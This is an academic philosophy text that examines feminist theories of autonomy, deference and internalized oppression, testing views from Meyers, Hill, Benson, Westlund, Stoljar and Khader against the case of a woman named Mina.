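Meyers accepts that skills offer no guarantee. She believes that, in the long run, women with well-developed skills are generally less likely to submit to oppressive practices and more likely to join with others against them. This prediction could be false. A better reply is that the skills can check one another. The student's introspection and reasoning may share a fault, so checking one against the other may not reveal it, but a friend who has never cared about clothes, or a memory of being happy at eleven in muddy shorts, gives her a partly independent check.

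If everyone the student knows and everything she reads supports the same standard, these checks fail too. Critics can then point to the norm's content to deny that it is hers. Meyers thinks this asks too much of women in the student's position, who would have to defy unjust institutions on their own before anyone counted them as autonomous. Meyers also points out that feminists have often changed their minds about which practices are oppressive. Both points are reasons to be cautious about judging people by what they choose, but they do not show that the student's standard is her own. A norm that has shaped every source she could consult is the hardest case for this theory, as it was for Christman's.

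### How much skill is enough?

Meyers distinguishes minimal, medial and full autonomy but draws no sharp lines between them. Minimally autonomous people have some disposition to consult themselves and act on what they find, while fully autonomous people have a complete and well-coordinated set of skills. As with cooking, we can still tell highly skilled people from those with little skill, even without sharp lines between levels.

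This reply works for describing people, but a doctor must either accept or reject a refusal of treatment, even when the patient has a medial degree of autonomy. It would also be dangerous to give people legal protection in proportion to their skill, especially if Meyers was right that women tend to have less of it. The law needs a low threshold that nearly every adult passes. Meyers admits that measuring someone's skills in an urgent clinical case would be fanciful, "if not downright comical". For such cases she borrows an idea from the philosopher Andrea Westlund and asks whether the patient can answer for her decision. Sensible answers to questions about her options are enough to treat her as autonomous.

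### Looking for the skills in Mina

Mina's decision to stay is very weak evidence of how skilled she is, since a woman could make it with any level of skill. With more time, we can ask her what she would miss if she stayed, when she last changed her mind about something important, and how an eldest child who left might defend that choice. We should ask when her parents are out of the room because, as Meyers notes, a woman can struggle to speak in front of a domineering husband but express herself clearly on her own. We should also check whether she acts on her answers, for example by enrolling on a course she says she wants to take.

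Being perceptive and resourceful in other matters is not enough to make a person autonomous. Meyers describes a devoted parent or novelist who has plenty of both qualities but uses them only to meet other people's standards, and never considers whether the life suits her. Mina might likewise nurse her father with great insight but never consider whether that life suits her.

Unpractised Mina, who has never questioned the norm, would probably do badly. She may fluently recite why the eldest stays but have no answer when we ask whether a two-year absence would break the rule. On Meyers's theory, her duty is not yet authentic, or only slightly so. The theory avoids the problem Christman's test had with her because it depends on how well she can use the skills now, not on a guess about what she would think after a different education.

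The verdict need not apply to everyone who has never examined a norm. Most people have never thought about their table manners, but if those manners began to make them miserable, they would notice and do something about it, so they are using their skills even when they aren't aware of it. Mina, who hasn't practised these skills, might not notice. Meyers is stricter about life plans, which she says we cannot presume to be autonomous until the person has scrutinized them. This requirement probably disqualifies many people who drifted into a marriage or a trade, and it is the least attractive part of the theory.

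Mina can also improve these skills. Suppose she spends a year talking to eldest children who left and to others who stayed gladly, keeps a diary, and takes a short job in another city. She comes home and tells her brother that she still wants to be the one who stays. She holds the same value as before, but on Meyers's account it has become her own.

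## Deference and servility

A year of practising these skills might not help deferential Mina, who stays because her father says the eldest stays. She could become very good at finding out what she wants, only to learn that she wants to keep doing what he says. Philosophers have argued about a similar woman for fifty years.

### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill first described this woman in *Women's Liberation*, a 1973 special issue of The Monist. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain, and moves to a new city for his career, considering her own friendships insignificant by comparison. He doesn't defer to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form her own interests, values or ideals, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. She is "quite glad, and proud" to serve him.

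Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, was puzzled by such cases because servility seems to be as much a vice as arrogance, but if a servile person sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain. He argues that she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, recalls thinking that she might not know she is an equal, or might know it but value that status less than she should. Telling a deferential wife that she is an equal might lead her to change her life if she didn't know it, but if she knew and didn't much care, she would agree and keep deferring to her husband.

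Philosophers now call the attitude the wife lacks "recognition self-respect". According to *What's a Woman Worth?*, people who have it value themselves as others' moral equals and will not tolerate violations of their rights. Lacking it is a moral fault, but a person's faults can be her own, as an arrogant man's arrogance is his. Critics who say that the wife does not govern herself therefore need an argument beyond her lack of self-respect.

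In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett isolates the problem by assuming that the husband doesn't threaten his wife with violence or a ruinous divorce, and that deferring to him isn't just the best of some very bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, and that most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships probably do so because their options are poor. But a woman who defers grudgingly because she needs somewhere to live is like someone who hands her purse to a mugger, in that the obstacle to her freedom is outside her. Hill's wife would defer even if she had a good job and her own flat.

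On these assumptions, the deferential wife can pass nearly every test we have considered. She is wholehearted, as Frankfurt requires, and she may judge that a wife's place is to serve, which would meet Watson's test. She may also have learned to defer the way other people learn their values, and feel no alienation when she looks back on how she learned it. Garnett thinks that theories that define autonomy as government by the real self cannot exclude her, because human psychology is so varied that any attitude could be central to someone's self. Theorists could instead disqualify her attitude because of its content, but they would then have to explain why a mistake about values is a failure of self-government.

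### Caring, serving and having no view

The wife in Hill's example gives her husband's wishes a great deal of weight, but people who love someone generally do the same, and a theory of autonomy should not rule them all out. Garnett therefore defines deference more narrowly. One person defers to another if she is disposed to treat the bare fact that he wants something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason, since she would have just as much reason to stand on one leg if he demanded that instead of her money. The wife responds to her husband's wishes in this way without any threat.

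Love is mainly a response to a person's interests. Suppose an elderly man wants to move in with his daughter, but his needs are so complex that he would be better off in a good care home. Caring for him would mean refusing, so if she takes him in just because he asks, she is obeying him. Trust in experts also differs from deference. A patient who takes whatever her doctor recommends is relying on his judgment. If he said one drug would be better for her but he would very much like her to take another, only a deferential patient would take the second.

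A wife might devote herself to her husband's interests, rather than his wishes, and get nothing in return. Garnett thinks the problem with her marriage is injustice, because both spouses look after his interests and neither looks after hers. If devotion alone took away her autonomy, a parent with a new baby would lose theirs too. This seems right, so the endorsing Mina is not deferential merely because she puts her parents' needs before her career.

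Serving other people can also be someone's own ideal. Garnett describes a woman who has always dreamt of serving her country. She enlists and then has to follow orders. Garnett says she has autonomously chosen a life with less autonomy, and so has the wife in Hill's example, who could stop deferring but doesn't want to. He compares such a life to a ghost-written book. Someone who writes up another person's plot has chosen to do so, but she is less fully the author than if she had devised the plot herself.

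Other people who defer have no ideal of service, because they have no view of their own about anything that matters to the person they defer to. If a wife who defers in this way is asked why wives should obey, she can say only that her husband thinks they should. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, calls deference deep when a person takes every challenge to her commitments to be addressed, through her, to someone else. If her husband told her to start thinking for herself, she would try because he had told her to.

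Hill's description of the deferential wife fits both a woman who holds the value of service as her own and one who doesn't. The wife's pride suggests that she has an ideal, but her tendency not to form her own values suggests that she has no standpoint from which to hold one. Garnett's account explains what both women lose by letting someone else make their decisions, but it gives no way to tell which of them holds the value as her own.

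### Benson and the physician's wife

In 1994, Paul Benson argued that a person can reason well and still fail to govern herself because she no longer thinks she is fit to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of an excitable, imaginative woman who is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, decides that she is psychologically unstable and treats her as if she were crazy. She loses confidence in herself and becomes helpless and disoriented. Her ability to reason is intact, but it leads her to distrust herself because the scientific establishment, which she also trusts, accepts the reasons for doing so.

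Benson thinks the deferential wife lacks a sense of her own worthiness to act. To have it, she must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of demands she thinks others might appropriately make of her. In 2005 he added that she must treat herself as fit and worthy to have the authority to speak for herself. She does not have to think she is her husband's equal. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, Benson (2011) says that his condition allows many non-liberal ideas of self-worth and that people in far from ideal relationships can meet it. He therefore calls his theory only weakly substantive.

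His example reveals a problem that endorsement theories miss. Suppose the physician's wife has always loved painting huge, violent seascapes. She still thinks it is a fine thing to do, but she stops because she assumes that her opinion of it is a symptom. The value seems as much hers as ever, but she no longer believes that her own approval counts for anything.

Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod both argue that autonomy requires self-trust. Govier argues that people can rely on their own reflection only if they have a sense of basic competence and worth that can survive criticism. She draws on the experiences of victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves and doubt their judgment afterwards. McLeod discusses Anna, who felt unable to express her grief after an early miscarriage, partly because the people around her did not think there was much to grieve over. McLeod also argues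 that self-trust must be justified, so someone who greatly overestimates her own competence can lack autonomy too.

These accounts fit people whose confidence has collapsed, but the wife in Hill's example is proud of herself. Westlund points out that such a woman lacks self-worth in the sense that she puts her own interests second, but has it in the sense that she thinks she has a proper role and plays it well. If someone criticized her housekeeping, she could answer by standards she accepts, and would probably enjoy doing so. Natalie Stoljar makes the same objection using Benson's own example of a college student, who may feel competent to answer to the fashion industry's norms because she believes they apply to her.

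Benson could require the wife to believe that her interests matter as much as her husband's. She would then not count as governing herself, but neither would people like the humble monk, who may govern himself well. The requirement would also bring Benson close to the direct limits on content that he wants to avoid.

### Westlund's two women

Westlund's test depends more on how a woman responds to other people than on what she thinks of herself. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who accept the same subordinate position. Only one is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if they don't convince her. Suppose a cousin asks each woman why God would want her to obey a man who is plainly less sensible than she is. The first admits that the question is awkward, thinks about it for a week, and comes back with an answer about humility. The second just keeps repeating a verse.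 According to Westlund, only the first woman governs herself.

Her condition is that a person must be disposed to hold herself answerable to outside critical perspectives, real or imagined, on the commitments that guide her actions. The person does not have to win the argument or explain herself to every stranger who asks, but she must treat legitimate requests for reasons as having a claim on her.

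Westlund developed this condition partly in response to Michael Bratman, who thinks that a person's long-term policies about her desires can speak for her because they help hold her life together over time. Stoljar's commentary, from the same symposium as Benson's, illustrates the disagreement with the example of someone who adopts an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. The policy might organize her weeks for years, but Westlund thinks we would naturally say that the depression was speaking. Similarly, when a deeply deferential wife explains why she is moving house again, we would say that her husband is speaking.

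Christman argues in the symposium that if answering questions matters because it helps people examine their reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. He concludes that the disposition is a form of competence, which need not involve relationships with other people. Westlund replies that a deeply deferential woman may be capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, and could probably answer the machine's questions adequately. But she doesn't expect this of herself or feel that she owes anyone an answer.

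### Does the test favour the articulate?

People learn to respond to challenges through schooling, open debate and contact with those who disagree with them. Stoljar points out that girls whose society denies them an education may never develop the disposition to do so, so Westlund's supposedly modest condition could be harder for them to meet than a requirement of private endorsement. She also raises the case of women who have the disposition but are never challenged, and who may therefore go through life without critical reflection.

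Westlund accepts that a woman can be answerable without anyone ever having challenged her. Most of us have some deeply held values that nobody has questioned, and she does not think this makes them any less autonomous. A woman who would reconsider if asked is different from one who wouldn't, even if nobody asks either of them. This is a good reply about women who have the disposition to reconsider, but it doesn't help those who, perhaps like unpractised Mina, never had the chance to develop it.

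A person can be answerable without being articulate. If we asked a shy woman why she obeys her husband, she might say nothing, then tell her sister three weeks later that she has been thinking about the question. She meets Westlund's condition, but most interviewers would already have recorded her as unresponsive. Interviewers may also wrongly conclude that someone meets the condition. Garnett notes that some deferential people are good at giving independent reasons for what they do, sometimes reasons supplied by the person they defer to. He suggests watching them over time. If a woman has excellent reasons for moving to Leeds, and equally good reasons for staying once her husband changes his mind, she is probably not acting on those reasons.

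### Is it content-neutral?

Westlund calls her condition formal, meaning it does not tell people what to value or how to justify it. Benson doubts this, because anyone who holds herself answerable is applying a standard to herself, and people disagree about when they owe one another an explanation and which challenges are legitimate.

Westlund answers that people need only be answerable and don't have to believe in answerability. Similarly, a theorist who says that autonomy consists in endorsing one's desires does not require people to endorse that theory. A man who rejects the idea that he owes his wife reasons for anything can still count as autonomous if he holds himself answerable for that opinion. Westlund adds that severe self-doubt could disable the abilities that any formal theory relies on, so there may be no sharp line between formal and weakly substantive theories.

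Westlund's condition allows people to reach any conclusion, but it restricts how they hold their commitments. Two monks might share a creed and both refuse to listen to arguments against it because they think human reason is corrupt. One would discuss whether that policy is wise. The other regards even this question as a temptation and walks away. Only the first meets the condition, although the second may be more faithful to what they both believe. We can accept that the second monk governs himself less, but it would be much worse if he therefore lost his right to refuse medical treatment.

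### Answering from inside the norm

Suppose a dinner guest asks the wife in Hill's example why she gave up her friends to follow her husband. She says a wife's place is with her husband. The guest asks why her husband shouldn't follow her instead, and she says a household needs one head. He asks if she misses her friends, and she says she does, and that a good wife bears it. She answers readily, but always by relying on the norm he is asking about. Stoljar's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that people who have embraced an oppressive norm are often confident enough to defend it. Westlund's theory may then count many of them as autonomous.

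In the symposium, James Rocha makes a similar point using Clayton Bigsby, a character in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who has written scores of books defending his views and doesn't know that he is black. Rocha says Bigsby could go on defending those views even after he finds out, so Westlund would have to call him autonomous. Westlund disagrees. She thinks Bigsby is in the grip of his values because he cannot entertain the possibility that he is mistaken. In her view, being answerable involves some humility about whether one could ultimately defend one's commitments.

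This reply shows that fluency is not enough, but it may require too much humility. Many people cannot seriously consider that slavery might have been acceptable, and we don't conclude that their opposition to it lacks autonomy. Westlund could say that they need only be willing to hear and answer objections, but Bigsby could do that too. She might do better to borrow Weimer's requirement that a person be able to review a value when unexpected evidence calls for it. Bigsby seems to fail this requirement, because his writings presumably imply that no black man could have written them, and he carries on after learning that he is black.

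Stoljar finds it implausible that the two fundamentalist women differ in their authentic selves, since each regards her faith as essential to who she is. Christman adds that a woman may answer every challenge and return to the values she started with, which were hers all along. Westlund had sometimes presented answerability as a test of whether a value is one's own, but in response to this debate she now accepts that authenticity and autonomy do not always go together. In her later chapter, *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which she thinks depends partly on a person's circumstances.

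If Westlund's concession is right, the woman who repeats a verse may own her faith as fully as the woman who discusses it. Answerability is still useful evidence of ownership. When a woman cannot see why anyone would ask her about her life rather than asking her husband, we have some reason to think that the value she is following is his.

### Mina and her father

Deferential Mina would drop the eldest child's duty if her father told her to, so the duty hardly seems to be her own value. Obedience to him might be, but that depends on facts the original story leaves out. She might be relying on his judgment about what is right, as a patient relies on a doctor's, or she might just be doing what he wants. Suppose he told her that an eldest child ought to leave and make her own life, but that he would like her to stay. If she left, she would be trusting his judgment, and if she stayed, she would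 be deferring to his will. Trusting his judgment so completely could also undermine her autonomy, but she would at least be trying to find out what is right.

We could then ask her why a grown woman should obey her father. She might say that he has given up a great deal for his children and that a family needs someone to settle things. If she is willing to consider why her brother doesn't have to obey him, she passes Westlund's test, and obedience seems to be her own ideal. Her father may still have wronged her by raising her to be deferential. Garnett argues that raising children this way is normally wrong because it cuts them off from a life they direct themselves.

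Or Mina might tell us to ask her father. She would then fail Westlund's test, and she may fail Benson's too if she thinks she is not the sort of person who could have an answer. This could affect more than her career. Garnett suggests that if a woman invited to join a complex medical study said "ask my husband", we would have to wonder whether she could validly consent. The same would be true of Mina if she referred the researchers to her father.

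The difference might become obvious if Mina's father later develops dementia and can no longer say what he wants. If she had made serving him her own ideal, she would start working out what was good for him, but if she had only ever done as he said, she might look for someone else to tell her what to do.

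## Internalized oppression and false consciousness

Deferential Mina defers to one man, but some norms teach a whole group to defer. Suppose Mina's parents had told her to stay because a girl's plans matter less than her brother's, and she grew up believing it. When friends ask if she really wants to turn down the job, she says yes and means it. This would be a case of internalized oppression, in which members of a subordinated group accept the norms that subordinate them. Some feminist philosophers think her approval, however sincere, does nothing to make the value hers.

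Their argument has three premises.

- False picture: the norm rests on a picture of some group that is false and that ranks its members below other people.
- Cause: the person holds the value because she belongs to that group and grew up in its position.
- Disqualification: a value that someone holds in this way is not her own.

These premises need different kinds of support. False picture is about the norm, so we can assess it without knowing anything about Mina. Cause is about Mina, and it may be false even in a town that thinks little of daughters, since she might be staying because she loves her mother. Disqualification is the philosophical claim, and it is narrower than the claim that every value society gives us is an imposition. Someone who accepts it can still say that Ivo's courtesy is his own, because his parents didn't teach him that he was inferior when they made him say goodnight.

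### Adaptive preferences, deformed desires and false consciousness

Jon Elster's classic example of an adaptive preference is a fox who decides he doesn't want some grapes after finding that he can no longer reach them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elster thinks an unconscious process changes the fox's preference and spares him the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. A fox who tasted the grapes and disliked them would instead have changed his preference because he learned something. Elster's fox isn't oppressed, and he doesn't need to believe anything false about grapes. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen use the term more broadly, to include preferences formed by lifelong habituation. In this sense, a girl who has never seen a woman read might have an adaptive preference not to read, even if she never wanted to.

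Ann Cudd uses the term "deformed desire" for cases where oppressed people come to want what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. A wealthy woman who starves herself to look right at parties may have a deformed desire even though she has plenty of food. A person has false consciousness when she believes the ideology that oppresses her. Cudd holds that deformed desires depend on such beliefs, but someone can have the belief without the desire. For example, a woman may believe that women are unfit for public office and still long to run for election.

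Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguished three ways in which ideological beliefs can be faulty. The evidence may not support them, they may help keep an oppressive arrangement going, or people may have acquired them in a way that discredits them. A belief can have one of these faults without the others. The belief that a wife who leaves will be poor may be well supported and still help to keep women in bad marriages, while a belief that a girl picked up from a self-interested uncle may happen to be true. A critic who shows only that a norm suits men has therefore not shown that the beliefs behind it are false or that people acquired them in a discrediting way.

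Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) discusses Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was "painful and bad" but also "a part of women's lot in life" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), something a woman had to put up with if she depended on men and had left her own family to live with her husband's.

Philosophers often cite her as an example of adaptive preference, but she differs from the fox, who stops wanting the grapes. The phrase "painful and bad" suggests that she still wanted a marriage without violence, and she did not desire the abuse. Her problem seems to have been a belief that was probably accurate in part, because a woman who relies on her husband for a home may have little choice but to put up with him. Her mistake was to treat a fact about her options as a fact about being a woman.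 This is a limited kind of false consciousness, and a person can have it while seeing very clearly how bad her situation is.

### The feminist intuition

Natalie Stoljar (2000) used the term "feminist intuition" for the claim that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". She based her discussion on Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances*. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, explains that Luker wanted to know why women with free access to contraception had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. The women knew about contraception, and Luker argued that they weren't irrational, because they had weighed the benefits and drawbacks of using it and decided to risk pregnancy.

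Some of those costs and benefits came from norms that the women mentioned in interviews. They said it was unseemly for a woman to plan for sex and wrong to have it before marriage, so getting contraceptives in advance would be embarrassing. They also said that childbearing made a woman worthier, and that it was normal for her to bargain for marriage by proving she was fertile. Stoljar argues that Luker's subjects pass the procedural tests of autonomy, because their attitudes are coherent, they know their own minds, and they endorse what they are doing. She thinks they are still not autonomous, because they act on oppressive norms they have internalized.

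Luker's interviews show that women cite these norms when they explain a risk they took, but not that accepting the norms causes women to take risks. Her subjects were all women whose risk had ended in an abortion. The study therefore left out women who accepted every one of the norms and always used contraception, as well as women who took the same risk and did not become pregnant. Luker also could not have identified her subjects before they became pregnant, so they were explaining their decisions in hindsight.

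A person can also cite a norm without accepting it. Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, distinguishes six ways a woman's choice can be related to deformed desires, and criticizes Stoljar for judging women's autonomy without knowing enough about them. Lee reports that Sperry offers another reading of the interviews. Women in the 1960s had strong economic and social reasons to marry, and Luker's subjects may have known that men would consider them "real women" only if they proved their fertility. In that case, they were responding to men's beliefs but did not necessarily share them. One woman stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry reads as a protest against deformed desires. Lee thinks some of the women probably fit Stoljar's description, but not all of them.

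Stoljar's wording is also too broad. If a woman campaigns against child marriage because her family married her off at thirteen, an oppressive norm of femininity has influenced what she wants, but nobody would say her cause isn't her own. The intuition is plausible only for preferences that depend on accepting the norm.

### The ability to see that a norm is false

Stoljar explains the intuition by arguing that women who have internalized such a norm lack normative competence, a skill that requires true beliefs and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions. In her view, a woman who believes that motherhood increases her worth is mistaken, and she cannot see the mistake because she has internalized the belief.

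Paul Benson held a similar view before he turned to self-worth. In work from around 1990, he argued that a free agent must be aware of the standards that apply to what she does, appreciate them, and be able to use them in judging her options. Charles points out that Benson rules out certain reasons for traditional choices, although critics sometimes accuse him of ruling out the choices themselves. On his view, a woman can freely wear make-up, but not if she does so because she believes that her worth depends on how attractive men find her. Mina could likewise stay autonomously out of gratitude to her parents, but not if she stayed because she believed that a girl's plans matter less. Benson also allows that a woman whose reasons fail his test in one area may govern herself well in others, such as her career.

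Normative competence requires both true beliefs and the ability to tell when a belief is false. Nearly everyone is wrong about something that matters to them, so if false beliefs were enough to disqualify a value, very few people's values would be their own. The inability to see the mistake is more important, but Stoljar seems to infer it from a woman's having internalized the norm. Women sometimes reject norms they have absorbed. Benson himself recommended consciousness-raising, in which women meet, compare their experiences and develop alternative standards. Such meetings may give women an ability they lacked, but it is at least as likely that many of them could always have seen the problem and had no one to discuss it with.

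Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, argues that theories of autonomy which ignore mistakes about values treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Mina's parents could keep her at home by inventing a story about an aunt who died of grief, or by teaching her that her plans matter less than her brother's. If the story interferes with her control over her life, it would be odd if the lesson didn't too.

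Christman could reply that the invented aunt matters because Mina would reject her duty if she learned the truth. The lesson about her worth may fail the same test. If she also believes that parents should treat their children fairly, she can reject the lesson by her own standards. Christman can then explain both cases without first showing that the lesson is false. The two approaches give different results only when a woman would accept the norm even after reflecting on everything else she believes.

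A theory of normative competence has to say whose standards a person must meet to count as competent. Benson's early work referred to the people and institutions with whom a person has concrete ties, such as friends, family and employers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a student who feels bad about her looks is perfectly competent by the standards around her, because she has absorbed them. If the theory uses better standards from elsewhere, it faces Christman's complaint that a person who meets them is no longer simply governing herself. Charles accepted Christman's complaint in a 2006 dissertation and concluded that theories like Benson's, whatever their merits, are not theories of autonomy.

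### Direct limits on content

Strong substantive theories hold that certain values can never be a person's own, however well the person reflects. Knutzen gives the example of a theory on which Adam and Eve are autonomous only as long as they don't eat the fruit of one particular tree. He observes that few philosophers restrict content so directly, and he doesn't find such theories compelling. A theory that requires only competence doesn't restrict content this way, because competent people can still choose badly.

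According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Babbitt imagines a version of Thomas Hill's deferential wife who has complete information, reasons well about how to get what she wants, and can vividly picture the consequences of each choice. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference over autonomy, because being inferior to men is part of her social and historical identity. Better reasoning wouldn't lead her to choose what is objectively in her interest. She would first have to undergo a conversion, after which habitual servility no longer defined her. Babbitt concludes that the concept of autonomy does not apply to a self that servility defines.

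I think this argument supports the opposite conclusion. If nothing the wife could learn or imagine would change her mind, and her servility is central to who she is, then the value seems to be hers about as fully as any value could be. People's own values often conflict with their interests, so the value could still be hers even if Babbitt is right that she would be much better off if she changed.

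Charles (2010), in *How should feminist autonomy theorists respond to the problem of internalized oppression?*, defends a strong substantive theory that focuses on internalized oppression, despite the dissertation's earlier conclusion. The dissertation had argued that calling these beliefs false understates what is wrong with them. They also place women below men, and we cannot identify an oppressive norm without making a value judgment about social relationships. Acknowledging that judgment is more candid than treating the problem as just a factual error. It also makes Disqualification harder to defend, because showing that a belief subordinates someone explains why it is objectionable, but not why it isn't her own.

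### The oppressor's values

Men absorb these norms too. Lee uses Diana Meyers's example of an "unregenerate macho male" who is expected to overpower his wife, may beat her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. He has accepted sexist convention and is blind to his own cruelty. By Stoljar's standard, he lacks normative competence, like the women in Luker's study.

Lee doesn't deny that internalizing oppressive norms removes competence, but she objects that Stoljar must then say oppressors and the people they oppress equally lack autonomy. She thinks a husband who beats his wife has more autonomy because of his social standing. If he stopped, people might think him soft, whereas a woman who used contraception might get a reputation for sleeping around and lose her chance of marrying. Since he would lose less by changing, Lee also thinks we should hold him liable for not changing.

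Lee's explanation is convincing about how much control the husband and the wife each have over their lives, but it doesn't settle whether either of them owns the belief that wives are inferior. If the wife doesn't own it because she absorbed it and cannot see that it is false, then the husband doesn't own it either, for the same reason. Yet most people would surely say that his contempt is his own. The same difficulty about upbringing arose with JoJo, the dictator's son, and his generous sister.

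A defender of the argument might answer that Cause doesn't apply to the husband, since he isn't a member of the group the belief demeans. But the defender would then have to explain why a belief is less a person's own when she loses by it. Perhaps the explanation is that people usually notice when an arrangement hurts them. If a woman accepts one that hurts her badly, we have some reason to suspect that something has interfered with her judgment, and we have no such reason about her husband, who benefits. This is a good reason to look more closely at how she came to accept the arrangement, though she may turn out to have thought about it very carefully.

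### Staying in a violent marriage

Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Friedman accepts that a person's choices in such conditions are less likely to reflect what she really cares about, but argues that they still can. If the woman's deepest commitment is to her marriage vows, Friedman says she stays autonomously. She may foresee that staying will reduce her future autonomy and decide that her vows matter more.

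According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman sets a threshold for autonomy. A woman who stays in a relationship and accepts norms that devalue autonomy is above the threshold, so her decision counts as autonomous, but she is less autonomous than women who reject those norms. The threshold is useful to a social worker who has to decide whether to treat the woman's decision as her own. The comparison above the threshold is harder to reconcile with Friedman's view that autonomy doesn't depend on what a person values. A content-neutral theory can take into account that fear and pressure make some people's reflection less reliable. But suppose that two women have reflected equally well and under equally little pressure, and only one of them values her own autonomy. If the other is less autonomous just for that reason, then autonomy depends partly on what a person values.

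### Women who bargain with a norm

Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. The women acknowledge that this severely limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also see benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, adds that they depend on income from a shrine, which they would lose if they stopped displaying their purity. Deniz Kandiyoti called this "bargaining with patriarchy", or getting what they can from an arrangement they have little power to change.

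Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. In her view, a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is literally coercing her. This standard suits Narayan's purpose of limiting when the state may interfere with people's choices. But it is much too easy to pass as a test of whether a value is someone's own, since even Mina would pass it on the morning after the hypnotist's visit.

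The women Narayan describes could pass a more demanding test. They know the disadvantages of veiling and can explain why they do it anyway, so their choice seems to be their own. But it may not express the value an outsider would expect. One woman might veil because she believes in modesty, while her sister thinks modesty is nonsense and veils because the shrine pays for her children's food. The sister hasn't internalized the norm, so trying to free her from false beliefs would be pointless.

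### A problem of welfare rather than autonomy

Serene Khader's work on adaptive preferences avoids the question of ownership. Khader defines an adaptive preference, in a definition Lee quotes, as one that a person forms in response to injustice and that conflicts with their "basic wellbeing". For example, a mother in a poor family may always eat last and least because she thinks a good mother should. She may have thought about it for years and be entirely sincere. Khader can say that hunger is bad for the mother, and that injustice has shaped her willingness to put up with it, while allowing that the value is her own.

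Khader also worries that calling such women nonautonomous encourages inappropriate attitudes towards them. An aid worker who thinks a woman's preferences aren't really hers may stop asking what she prefers, which Khader considers unjustified.

But this approach requires some view of what is good for people, and people disagree about that. A nun who fasts might object that hunger is part of a good life. Khader can reduce this problem by concentrating on basic needs such as food and physical safety, which people agree on more. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, instead keeps the connection with autonomy but sets requirements for the options a person has rather than for what she ends up preferring. We would then ask whether the mother has the option to eat earlier, and leave the choice to her.

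### Does anyone absorb a norm completely?

The argument for discounting a person's endorsement is strongest when applied to someone who believes the demeaning picture, feels nothing that conflicts with it, and has no other values that could lead her to question it. The women in these examples are rarely like that. Vasanti thought the abuse was bad, and the Pirzadi women can list the disadvantages of seclusion. Khader argues that many oppressed people feel a conflict between what they want and what their society allows, and that this makes them especially good at noticing what is wrong with its institutions.

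A person can also follow an oppressive norm while holding a value that conflicts with it. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, discusses a student who performed in violent, misogynistic pornography and said the work made her feel strong, independent and in control. Martin doesn't think the student simply wanted subordination, because the values she describes are close to autonomy itself. On Martin's view, people discover what they value partly by acting on it, and they have to do so in ways their culture recognizes. A culture that presents sexual submission as liberation gives a young woman a bad way to pursue a good aim. If so, telling her to value her independence wouldn't address the problem, because she already does.

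Benson makes a related point using Angela Davis's account of enslaved women who cared for their families. As Charles explains, slaveholders simply expected these women to do this work. To the enslaved, it helped their community survive, and in a society that treated them as property, it was a form of resistance. Anyone who assumed that the women were acting on the slaveholders' norm would have misunderstood them.

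The evidence of inner conflict does not rule out that some people absorb a norm completely. It comes from women who felt some conflict, and a woman who had fully absorbed the norm would have no complaint for a researcher to record. But observers can also be too quick to assume that a woman has adapted. In a survey reported in *Adaptive Preferences*, people who considered the case of a woman enduring domestic violence often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. This shows how people interpret her behaviour, but not whether they are right.

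Oppression is more likely to make people absorb particular beliefs completely than to take over everything they value. Benson's student may have no way of questioning what she believes about her looks, though she thinks independently about her studies and her friends. If the argument succeeds, it disqualifies only the values that depend on such beliefs, and does not justify ignoring everything else a woman says about how she wants to live.

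### Not hers, bad for her, and open to override

Suppose the argument succeeds for the version of Mina who thinks a girl's plans matter less, so her duty isn't her own. It is a separate claim that the duty is bad for her, and another that other people may override it.

A value can be good for someone without being her own. If a hypnotist gave Mina a passion for swimming, she might wake up with a value that wasn't hers and become healthier and happier because of it. Likewise, even if she learned her duty to her parents from a demeaning lesson, looking after them might suit her much better than the job abroad would have.

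A value can also be bad for someone even if others have no right to override it. Climbing high mountains kills many people who love it, but we generally let adults climb. In such cases, the value may well be the person's own, which is a strong reason to leave her alone.

If a value isn't a woman's own, one objection to interfering with it becomes weaker, but others remain. Khader argues that hard paternalism, which places heavy burdens on what a person has chosen, often makes oppressed people worse off. If reformers closed the Pirzadi women's shrine, the women would lose their income whether or not they had internalized the norm of modesty. Restricting beauty practices might free some women from one kind of pressure while depriving disabled women of a way to resist a culture that portrays them as lacking sexuality. It might also confirm the view that women can't make decisions for themselves.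 And reformers who override women's objections lose information that could have helped them see what was wrong with the reform.

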